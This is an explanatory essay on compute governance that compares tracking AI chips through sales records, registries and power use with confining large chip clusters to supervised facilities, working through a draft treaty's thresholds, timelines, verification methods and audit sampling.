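# Tracking AI chips through sales, shipments and electricity use, compared with confining them to supervised facilities

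## Why follow chips at all, and what are the two ways of doing it?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. The largest AI systems get nearly all their computing power, or "compute", from AI chips, which are processors built for data centres and suited to training and running large AI models. The term excludes gaming cards and the ordinary processors in home computers. The standard example is Nvidia's H100; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A government that wants to limit, license or monitor the most powerful AI systems has to find out who can build them, and the chips are harder to hide than anything else the work requires.

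The authority can follow the chips in two ways. Under tracking, owners may keep AI chips wherever they like. The authority learns who holds them, how many and where from sales and shipment records, reports from the chips themselves, and electricity use. Under control by location, the law allows large groups of AI chips only in known, supervised facilities.

### The case for chips

The usual argument for following chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms, compute, and the people who put these together. All of these except compute are very hard to police. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is difficult to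 measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do about it. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, and while one company is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can.

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because a large cluster of AI chips fills an industrial building and draws dozens of megawatts. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated, because very few firms make the chips or the machines that produce them.

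Chips are worth following because compute is a major input to AI models. The compute behind notable models doubled roughly every six months from about 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, much faster than chips got cheaper. Developers paid for that growth because more compute reliably produced better models. Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, told Flaherty in *Call to tag and track high end AI chips* that governing models at the point of use could be "like chasing shadows", and that regulators should look upstream.

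The argument has weaknesses, and Sastry and colleagues concede most of them. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, let alone for how dangerous it is. A specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, might be risky at a small fraction of the frontier's scale, and the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. Detection also depends on training staying in large facilities. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, which means accepting that some risky work will escape oversight.

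### Why the rules aim at training

Training produces a model. Chips process a very large amount of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question.

Inference, or running finished models, is difficult to regulate because a single copy of a model needs so few chips. A frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett puts the parameters of the top open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) at around one terabyte, which thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could just about hold. Inference still accounts for most AI computing because so many people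 use the models; Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of 90% from Amazon's cloud business.

A limit on large groups of chips therefore loses most of its effect once a model has been trained. Barnett argues that if someone did train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters capable of running it, which he thinks could be prohibitively difficult. He also cautions that the sharp divide between training and inference reflects how developers build AI now, and that a model able to do AI research could speed up progress through inference alone.

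### FLOP, chips, time and watts

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The two measures are easy to mix up, and a rule can use either.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would start somewhat below that level. Executive Order 14110,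 which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its general reporting threshold much higher, at 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

Chips differ in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. The H100-equivalent is a unit that measures chips by how many H100s would do the same work. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion FLOP per second, the H100's peak speed on numbers stored in 16 bits. A chip with twice that speed counts as two. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also matter for training, though less.

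No chip runs at its peak all the time, because it has to wait for data, for other chips and for restarts after a fault. The share of the peak that goes into useful work is called utilisation, and any estimate of training time depends on it. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation with numbers stored in 8 bits, a less precise format in which the H100 is about twice as fast. The halving and the doubling cancel out, so one H100-equivalent does about 10^15 useful FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 10^9 chip-seconds, which is a million seconds (about 12 days) on a thousand chips or about two years on sixteen.

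The same chip count can be used to estimate electricity use. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a rating of 700 watts for each H100. Including the rest of the server raises this to nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, based on the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues cite for a machine with eight H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. Since servers seldom draw their rated maximum, 1 to 1.3 kilowatts is a reasonable range for a chip with its share of server and cooling.

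| H100-equivalents | Power, with server and cooling | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16–21 kW | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 3 hours | 12 days |

The times are based on the work dividing evenly among the chips and each chip doing 10^15 useful FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic", and published runs suggest they are more optimistic than realistic. Meta reached 38–43% utilisation when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling such systems. In 16-bit arithmetic that is about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 5.6 × 10^14, or 56%, on only 128 H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running on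 Nvidia's newer B300, and 18% including restarts. A B300 is nominally worth 2.3 H100-equivalents, but at that utilisation it delivered roughly the same useful FLOP per second as one of Meta's H100s.

At Meta's rate, the times in the table are all about 2.5 times as long, so 10^24 FLOP takes 29 days on a thousand chips and five years on sixteen. A regulator asking how much an evader could do with a hidden cluster errs on the safe side by assuming 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. An analyst who used that figure to infer from a company's known chips what it has already trained would overestimate how much training it has done.

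### Tracking, control by location, and two things people mistake for the latter

The main tool for tracking chips is a registry, a database of individual AI chips and their owners that is updated at every sale or transfer. An essay in the magazine Asterisk points out that states and markets already keep such lists for cars, shares and nuclear material. Chip makers also already mark their products with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. Where no registry exists, auditors can partly reconstruct one from commercial paperwork. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes taking a random sample of chips and tracing each from manufacturer to final facility, because following every chip through every reseller is not feasible.

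Control by location also restricts where chips may be kept. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter, though existing large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. This approach still depends on tracking, because someone has to find existing chips before they can be moved into supervised facilities and follow new ones from the factory to the facility. The disagreement is over whether knowing where the chips are is enough without restricting where they can be.

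Export controls differ from control by location, though both concern where chips go. Export controls restrict which countries and buyers a firm may sell to. The US rules of October 2022, for example, prohibited sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. Inside a permitted country, such rules let a lawful buyer put ten thousand chips in an unmarked warehouse. Control by location would forbid that warehouse in any country that had adopted it, but would allow the same chips in a monitored data centre in China. A scheme can include both, as the draft treaty does by also presuming against selling AI chips to countries that stay outside it. Export controls also depend on tracking, because a ban on selling to someone has little effect if nobody checks where the chips end up.

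Location verification is also a form of tracking, although its name can suggest confinement. It checks remotely that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. In the version that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes, servers at known places send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. The paper rightly lists this under chip tracking, next to ownership registries, because the check gives information about where a chip is but doesn't restrict where it can go. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise treats it as an alternative to sending inspectors to count chips.

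### Who has the chips, where they are, and what they are doing

A regulator may want to know who holds a chip, where it is and how it is being used, but learning one of these may not reveal the others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assigns each to a separate mechanism: registries for custody, location tracking for place, and metering built into the chip for use.

Public data has so far revealed much more about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects statistics on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for facilities housing only 15%. This comparison somewhat understates how many chips could be located,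 since the catalogue covers only the largest sites and a government could demand addresses.

Sales records mainly show who has the chips. Shipment records show where they were delivered, though the chips may have moved since, and electricity use can point to a building that draws far more power than its neighbours. None of these reveals much about what the chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI development happens on chips rented over the internet, so even a perfect registry would often list Amazon, Microsoft or Google but not the customer using the chips. They suggest that cloud companies check their customers' identities and report very large jobs, much as banks do with suspicious accounts.

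Power readings do not reliably show what chips are doing either. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power consumption alone if the operator is a state that wants to disguise it. To learn what the chips are doing, a regulator needs access to the machines: inspectors in the building, instruments on the network cables, or a log of declared work that someone can check by rerunning part of it.

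## How would control by location work?

Inspectors can examine machines only if they know where the machines are and can enter the buildings that hold them. Control by location would guarantee both for every large group of AI chips, but few people have worked out how. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only one, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would gather chips into monitored facilities. The design therefore comes largely from a single document, and Scher and colleagues call many of their own numbers best guesses.

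### Which chips the rule covers

The draft requires supervision for any group of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the limit, as does a single GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia server the size of a cabinet.

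The limit of sixteen chips is a compromise. Under the draft's optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and two years to reach the banned 10^24. Its owner could therefore do some medium-sized training undetected, but training at the banned scale would be impractical. Sixteen chips cost about half a million dollars, and very few private individuals own that many, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They still allow for lowering the limit to eight.

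Smaller groups of chips may stay where they are, provided their owners don't link them together or rotate them between sites to avoid inspection. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips but would not have to register every one. Someone could exploit this by buying chips in small lots. Scher and colleagues reply that few loose chips will be left once the clusters are registered, and that whistleblowers would help to expose new clusters. There is no evidence yet for either claim.

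### How the chips would get there

Governments would do much of the work before the treaty took effect, by tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, preparing buildings to receive chips and training inspectors. The treaty would then bring clusters under supervision in order of size.

| Deadline | Clusters under supervision | Main work at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Inspectors go to the big data centres and stop anyone removing chips; the sites keep running |
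| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Authorities find the remaining large sites through sales records, interviews and inspections |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | Owners move clusters below 1,000 into secured facilities, and international inspectors accompany the major transfers |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | Authorities search for the smallest covered clusters |

The largest clusters have the earliest deadlines because they are the easiest to find and could be used to break the rules most quickly. They also hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues fitted a statistical curve to data on known AI supercomputers and estimated that the first few deadlines would cover the great majority of chips, although most clusters are small and have later deadlines.

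The draft contradicts itself on the final deadline. Its legal text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, while the timetable in its appendix allows two years. Two years is more plausible, given the doubts about finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips. But a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 117 days, so it could finish six such runs within two years.

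Owners would keep title to their chips. A data centre above 10,000 H100-equivalents would stay in place if inspectors could secure it. Otherwise, its chips would have to move. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would send their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft has no general rule for sizes in between. Governments could encourage the move by subsidising electricity, or they could buy the chips. They could also pay a reduced price for broken chips, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

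Once the chips were in place, each government would update a register of their types, serial numbers and locations at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

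### What supervision inside a facility adds

The treaty lets owners keep running existing models and bans only certain kinds of training, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. A developer who wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

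Catching undeclared training is harder. One method is to limit the speed of the cables between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so slow connections would leave a site able to serve users but poorly suited to large-scale training. Inspectors could also compare the operator's log of declared work with readings of power, heat and network traffic, and rerun parts of that work to see whether the results match.

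Only some of the methods for supervising a facility are ready to use. Human inspectors and cameras are ready, and nuclear regulators already rely on both. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras to watch nuclear material, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable today, with staffing as the main constraint. The same paper reports that software can recognise AI training from power, network and processor readings with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work.

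Rerunning declared work to verify it needs more research, because no protocol is yet both efficient and provably secure. In the usual scheme, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and an inspector repeats the training between two snapshots to check that the first leads to the second. External limits on cabling and cluster size are closer to practical use than bandwidth limits built into the chips, which the paper classes as speculative.

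Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They describe network taps, which copy the traffic between chips for analysis, and sensors that measure power use. Engineers could fit versions of both to existing machines, which is an advantage over features that need new chips. But Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get round these devices, and the chips' own security features, until research has made substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, though they work only if someone involved reveals what they know or lies unconvincingly.

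If inspectors still cannot verify how chips are being used, the draft requires the facility to switch them off, and someone then checks that they stay off. This fallback is a major reason for Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in supervised facilities, because an operator can cut power to every chip in a building from a single point. Cutting power needs no new technology, unlike the remote off-switches that some engineers want to build into chips. It could also be expensive, because chips without continuous on-site monitoring might have to stay off until better tools arrive, as Scher and colleagues accept.

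Scher and colleagues write that governments might not need to gather chips in one place if the chips could report their own use securely. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop reporting features secure enough to withstand a capable state, after which owners would still have to retrofit or replace their chips. Much of the case for control by location therefore depends on how long remote checks remain easy to defeat.

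### Why a lower training limit brings in smaller clusters

The 16-chip rule follows from the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, but other proposals differ on where to set that limit. *Taking control* (2023) also recommended 10^24, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI training and gives 10^25 as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, though Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) proposes a hard cap of 10^27, with reporting from 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten give 10^27 for Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* as well.

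Dividing each limit by the work one chip can do in the time an evader is willing to wait gives the number of chips the evader would need to reach that limit. The draft treaty's numbers imply a wait of two years, or 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, if each H100-equivalent does 10^15 useful FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Training limit (FLOP) | H100-equivalents that reach it in two years | Power, with server and cooling |
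|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 16 | 16–21 kW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 160 | 160–210 kW |
| Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 16,000 | 16–21 MW |

An authority enforcing a limit of 10^27 could ignore everything smaller than a large industrial data centre, but a limit of 10^24 would require it to find and supervise even a few servers in a back room. In each case, an evader prepared to wait four years would need only half as many chips. The calculation is hypothetical for every proposal except the draft treaty, because the others leave chips where they are and rely on tools such as licences, registries and limits built into the chips.

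A high limit would be far easier to enforce, but Scher and colleagues argue for the low one because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and guessing too high could be disastrous. They also want a margin for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^27 would have to drop to 10^24 in a little over six years to hold back the same capability, and the 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips within two years. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, which is probably its most controversial provision.

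The low limit would stop work that many companies regard as routine, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Because people can already download many of those models, the draft also limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues expect the limits to change, and so do Al Ramiah and colleagues, who would have an expert panel lower the limit when broad tests show that developers are getting the same performance from less compute. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

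### Objections to gathering chips in supervised facilities

Foreign inspectors are unlikely to get free access to military and intelligence data centres. Scher and colleagues propose more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners at these sites, and acknowledge that the unequal treatment might look unfair. This exception may be necessary to get governments to sign, but it puts the least human inspection where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project, and it depends on automated equipment that is not ready.

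Undeclared sites raise the same problem. Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council must first approve the visit by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. This is the weakest part of the design, because inspections are the most direct check and these two countries most need to check each other. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, but that is awkward when the treaty allows the host to refuse by vote. Scher and colleagues fall back on each country's own spying and on asylum for whistleblowers.

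Cost is a less serious objection, though nobody has estimated it. Most chips would not move, because they are already in the large data centres that the treaty would convert in place. A cluster of 1,000 H100s was worth about $31 million in 2025, and a site receiving one would need to supply 1 to 1.3 megawatts of power. Scher and colleagues accept that the moves might have to wait for new data centres. They also say that remote use is no great burden, because cloud customers already work that way. That seems fair for most companies, but less so for owners who bought chips to keep sensitive data in the building.

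The danger of concentrating compute in few hands is harder to answer. Owners would still legally own their chips, but ownership is worth less when officials can forbid a training run or cut the power. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse centralised chips and the monitoring that goes with them. They mainly reply that having no treaty would be worse, because a company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This will persuade only those who think superintelligence is a realistic possibility, and it doesn't make the treaty's powers safer. Baker and colleagues suggest more direct safeguards, such as limiting oversight to very large uses of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, though gathering those approvals would give a violator more time.

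Concentrating chips also makes them easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues count this as a benefit, because a country that broke the treaty could expect others to disable its facilities, and the draft permits military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. A government that feared attack might therefore want to keep its chips scattered.

Finally, the political will is missing. Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. They think that could change if leaders came to believe in even a 10% chance of human extinction, and they sketch less demanding steps to take first. The two governments could exchange confidential lists of data centres and their capacities, then notify each other of large training runs, then test verification methods together before accepting any binding limit. Most of these steps would be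 useful for tracking even if nobody ever moved a chip. But each year of waiting adds chips to find, and the limit would come too late for any dangerous model trained before it took effect.

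## How can sales and shipment records show who has the chips?

AI chips leave records at every stage from manufacture to disposal, but the early records are much better. A handful of companies make nearly all the chips, so an authority could easily count them at the factory. The chips then pass through server makers, distributors, cloud companies and dealers, and nobody keeps a common record of who has them.

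### From the factory to the scrapyard

A factory prints the circuits of many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts it up. A packaging plant mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which can supply data fast enough for AI work. The finished chips go to a server maker, which often installs eight in a machine and ships it to the buyer, sometimes through a distributor.

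| Stage | Who does it | Record at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Printing machines | ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines | Sale and servicing of each machine |
| Processor wafers | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | Wafers made for each customer |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Deliveries to chip companies |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC, using a process called CoWoS | Finished chips and their serial numbers |
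| Sale | Nvidia and AMD; Google and Amazon have mostly kept their own chips | Invoices and reported revenue |
| Servers and distribution | Many firms, including Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn | Invoices, shipping papers, customs declarations |
| First owner | Mainly five large US companies | Purchase orders and asset lists |
| Resale and scrapping | Anyone | Private invoices, if any |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that so few firms control the early stages that governments could monitor every new chip, or halt production if necessary. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimated that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips. He proposes a chain of custody, in which someone signs for each batch at every step and the last person to sign is responsible for anything that goes missing. He worries more about the plants that cut and package wafers,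 because there are more of them, although TSMC dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need.

Parts suppliers' records provide an independent check on the factory's count. If the three memory makers deliver enough memory for 1.1 million chips and the chip companies report making a million, the difference needs an explanation. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components describes estimates of how much TSMC wafer output, CoWoS packaging and memory each leading chip designer used in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch uses these figures to test its estimates of chip sales. A government could demand the suppliers' delivery records and check the count much more precisely.

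Nvidia's sales records may not show who will run its chips, because it often sells through server makers and distributors and books the revenue when it delivers to them. An Nvidia invoice may list a server maker, while the company that will run the chips appears only on the server maker's invoice some weeks later. An investigator needs both companies' records, and the distributor's as well if one is involved.

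The World Trade Atlas warns that customs data can't separate AI chips from ordinary ones, because the standard product codes cover processors, memory and computers of all kinds. Analysts can still combine customs data with production data to compare countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports one such estimate, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate doesn't identify who owns the chips within each country.

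### How a chip registry would work

A registry would combine these records into one. The maker would enter each chip under its serial number when it leaves packaging. Each seller would report the buyer and the date, and the buyer would confirm receipt. An owner who scrapped a chip would have to prove it. Inspectors would visit owners and compare the chips they found with the registry entries.

Shavit's version is a directory that an international group of governments would run jointly, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for its members. An inspector could read a chip's serial number by eye or with software. If an owner claimed to have lost or destroyed many chips at once, the governments would investigate. Shavit would exempt individuals who buy a few data-centre chips, provided they hold only a small share of the total.

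In 2024, the research organisation Convergence Analysis outlined a national chip registry for the United States. Registering new chips would be simple because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the high-end AI chip market, so the government would need only two or three companies to cooperate. Reporting later transfers would be harder. American organisations already report transfers of military technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which offers a precedent for transfers within the United States, but no existing US rule required two foreign companies to report a sale between themselves.

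Convergence Analysis suggests closing that gap with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A foreign owner that failed to report a sale could lose access to future American chips. The group expects allies to object to this as overreach, and it says the Commerce Department's export-control bureau lacks the money to run such a scheme without help from Congress. The penalty would deter a cloud company that needs next year's chips, but not a front company set up to place one order and disappear.

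The report's claim that a global registry would quickly reduce smuggling is a prediction, since nobody has tried one. ITAR is a mixed precedent. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted to put commercial satellites under ITAR in 1998 recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by selling "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. He is arguing against new chip controls, and the satellite rules did much more than require reports. Still, a registry that covered only American chips would give some buyers a reason to prefer non-American chips.

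Nuclear material accounting is the closest model for keeping records of chips. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a ledger of material received, shipped and in stock, and IAEA inspectors compare the ledger with what they measure. They call any difference "material unaccounted for". Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they come in whole, numbered units, whereas a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid always has some measurement error. But chips are harder to track from owner to owner, because any company can buy and sell them, while nuclear material stays within a small number of licensed plants.

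### What the law requires today

No US measure in force in early December 2026 amounts to a registry. The closest is the export licence, which creates a record only of the transactions it covers. Applicants have to tell the Commerce Department where the chips will go and who will use them. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has.

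A bill called the Chip Security Act would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require some means of tracking the location or checking the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The PolicyRisk summary of the House bill describes the beginnings of a registry, in which Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip, with its location and user, and make licence holders supply the information.

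Under a draft from the House Select Committee on China, licence holders would also have to report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or showed signs of tampering. This duty would apply only once they had such information, so a seller who never asks about its chips would have little to report.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) leaves a lot to the Commerce Department. In place of any new technology, it would accept regular on-site audits or a US-based company's certification that all its chips are accounted for. Stocktaking is an old method, so this partly answers the chip industry's complaint that security mechanisms are untested. But a company could also satisfy the rule by certifying its own chips, if Commerce accepted its controls.

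The biggest gap is chips inside the United States. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 applies only to chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. If about 72% of AI compute is in the United States, any record built on this bill would leave out most of the world's stock. An authority enforcing a limit on training could not accept that gap. An authority trying to stop smuggling to China might, although smugglers could export chips from the unrecorded US stock.

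### How many chips are unaccounted for?

With a working registry, an authority could find the gap by subtraction:

**chips made − chips retired − chips declared = chips unaccounted for**

Declared chips have to include those still in the maker's warehouse. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported about 700,000 unsold H200s, a close relative of the H100, at the start of 2026. Leaving out a stockpile that size would create a large gap with an innocent explanation.

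There are no declarations to subtract yet, so the best substitute is Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use its totals of 20.2 million chips in the world and 15.7 million with a known owner. They call the units chips, but these are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different, since Google's newest chip counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents and older chips count as a fraction of one.

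If the 15.7 million counted as declared and nobody had retired any chips, the gap would be 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or 22% of the total. Most of these chips aren't hidden. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch counts as a group. The other 3.4 million belong to various owners, including smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough guess is that further research would leave about a million unaccounted for.

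Epoch AI's ownership figures are also only estimates, because it has not followed individual chips. Its *Methodology* explains that Epoch's analysts start from Nvidia's revenue and divide it among buyers, using Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers, outside analysts' estimates and the buyers' own capital spending. These sources can disagree widely. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 2024, whereas Meta had said that January that it planned to buy about 340,000. This method also can't detect smuggling, because a smuggled chip is probably still counted in Epoch's total under its first buyer.

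Epoch has identified sites that hold about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the total. The locations of the other 17 million are not public, though most are presumably in ordinary company data centres.

An error of even 1 per cent in this total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents could leave about 200,000 unaccounted for. If someone networked them, at 10^15 useful FLOP per second each, they could together perform 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about six days, or in two weeks at the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3. A single site of that size would draw 200 to 260 megawatts and be hard to hide, but the count alone wouldn't show whether the missing chips were at one site or many.

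Public estimates have errors much larger than 1%. Most ranges on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. For Google's own chips alone, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which is seven times as wide as the 1% error. Epoch covers only five chip designers and leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft make for themselves. It also does not explicitly adjust for retired chips, on the grounds that recent sales are much larger than old ones.

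A government with access to factory records could count the chips made far more accurately, perhaps almost exactly. The number retired would then become a weak point. Suppose owners reported scrapping 5% of the stock in a year, or about a million H100-equivalents. If one in five of those were falsely reported, owners would be hiding 200,000. This is a good reason for the draft treaty's rule that inspectors must certify the destruction of each broken chip.

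The same percentage error also leaves more chips unaccounted for each year as the total grows. Epoch reports that AI computing capacity grew about 2.6 times in a recent year, and that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. If the world total grew by 2.5 times in 2026, it would end the year at about 50 million H100-equivalents, and a 1% error would be 500,000.

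### Checking the declared chips by random sample

No authority could inspect 20 million chips, but it wouldn't have to. An inspector can draw serial numbers at random from the registry and ask the owners to produce those chips. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding the chip in its place. The chance that *n* checks find at least one gap is therefore

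**1 − (1 − *f*)^*n***

If 1% of the chips in a registry are missing, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The size of the registry hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 299 checks work about as well for 20 million chips as for 200,000.

| Share missing | Missing from a registry of 20 million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
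|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 29,956 |

Checking a sample of chips suits a high training limit much better than a low one. An inspector who checks 299 chips and finds them all can be fairly confident that less than 1% are missing, but 1% is nearly 200,000 chips. Ruling out smaller gaps takes proportionally more checks. For the draft treaty's 10^24 training limit, the inspector would need to rule out a gap of just over 16 chips, which would take more than three million checks.

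The audits must also come as a surprise. The House committee's text allows "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners who know the date can move things before the auditor arrives. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. An owner short of chips could borrow some for the day, and only a check of particular serial numbers at short notice would expose the borrowing. Sampling also costs more in practice than the formula suggests. Inspectors would want to check many chips per visit to save on travel, but missing chips are likely to come from a few dishonest owners, whom a sample drawn from a few sites could easily miss.

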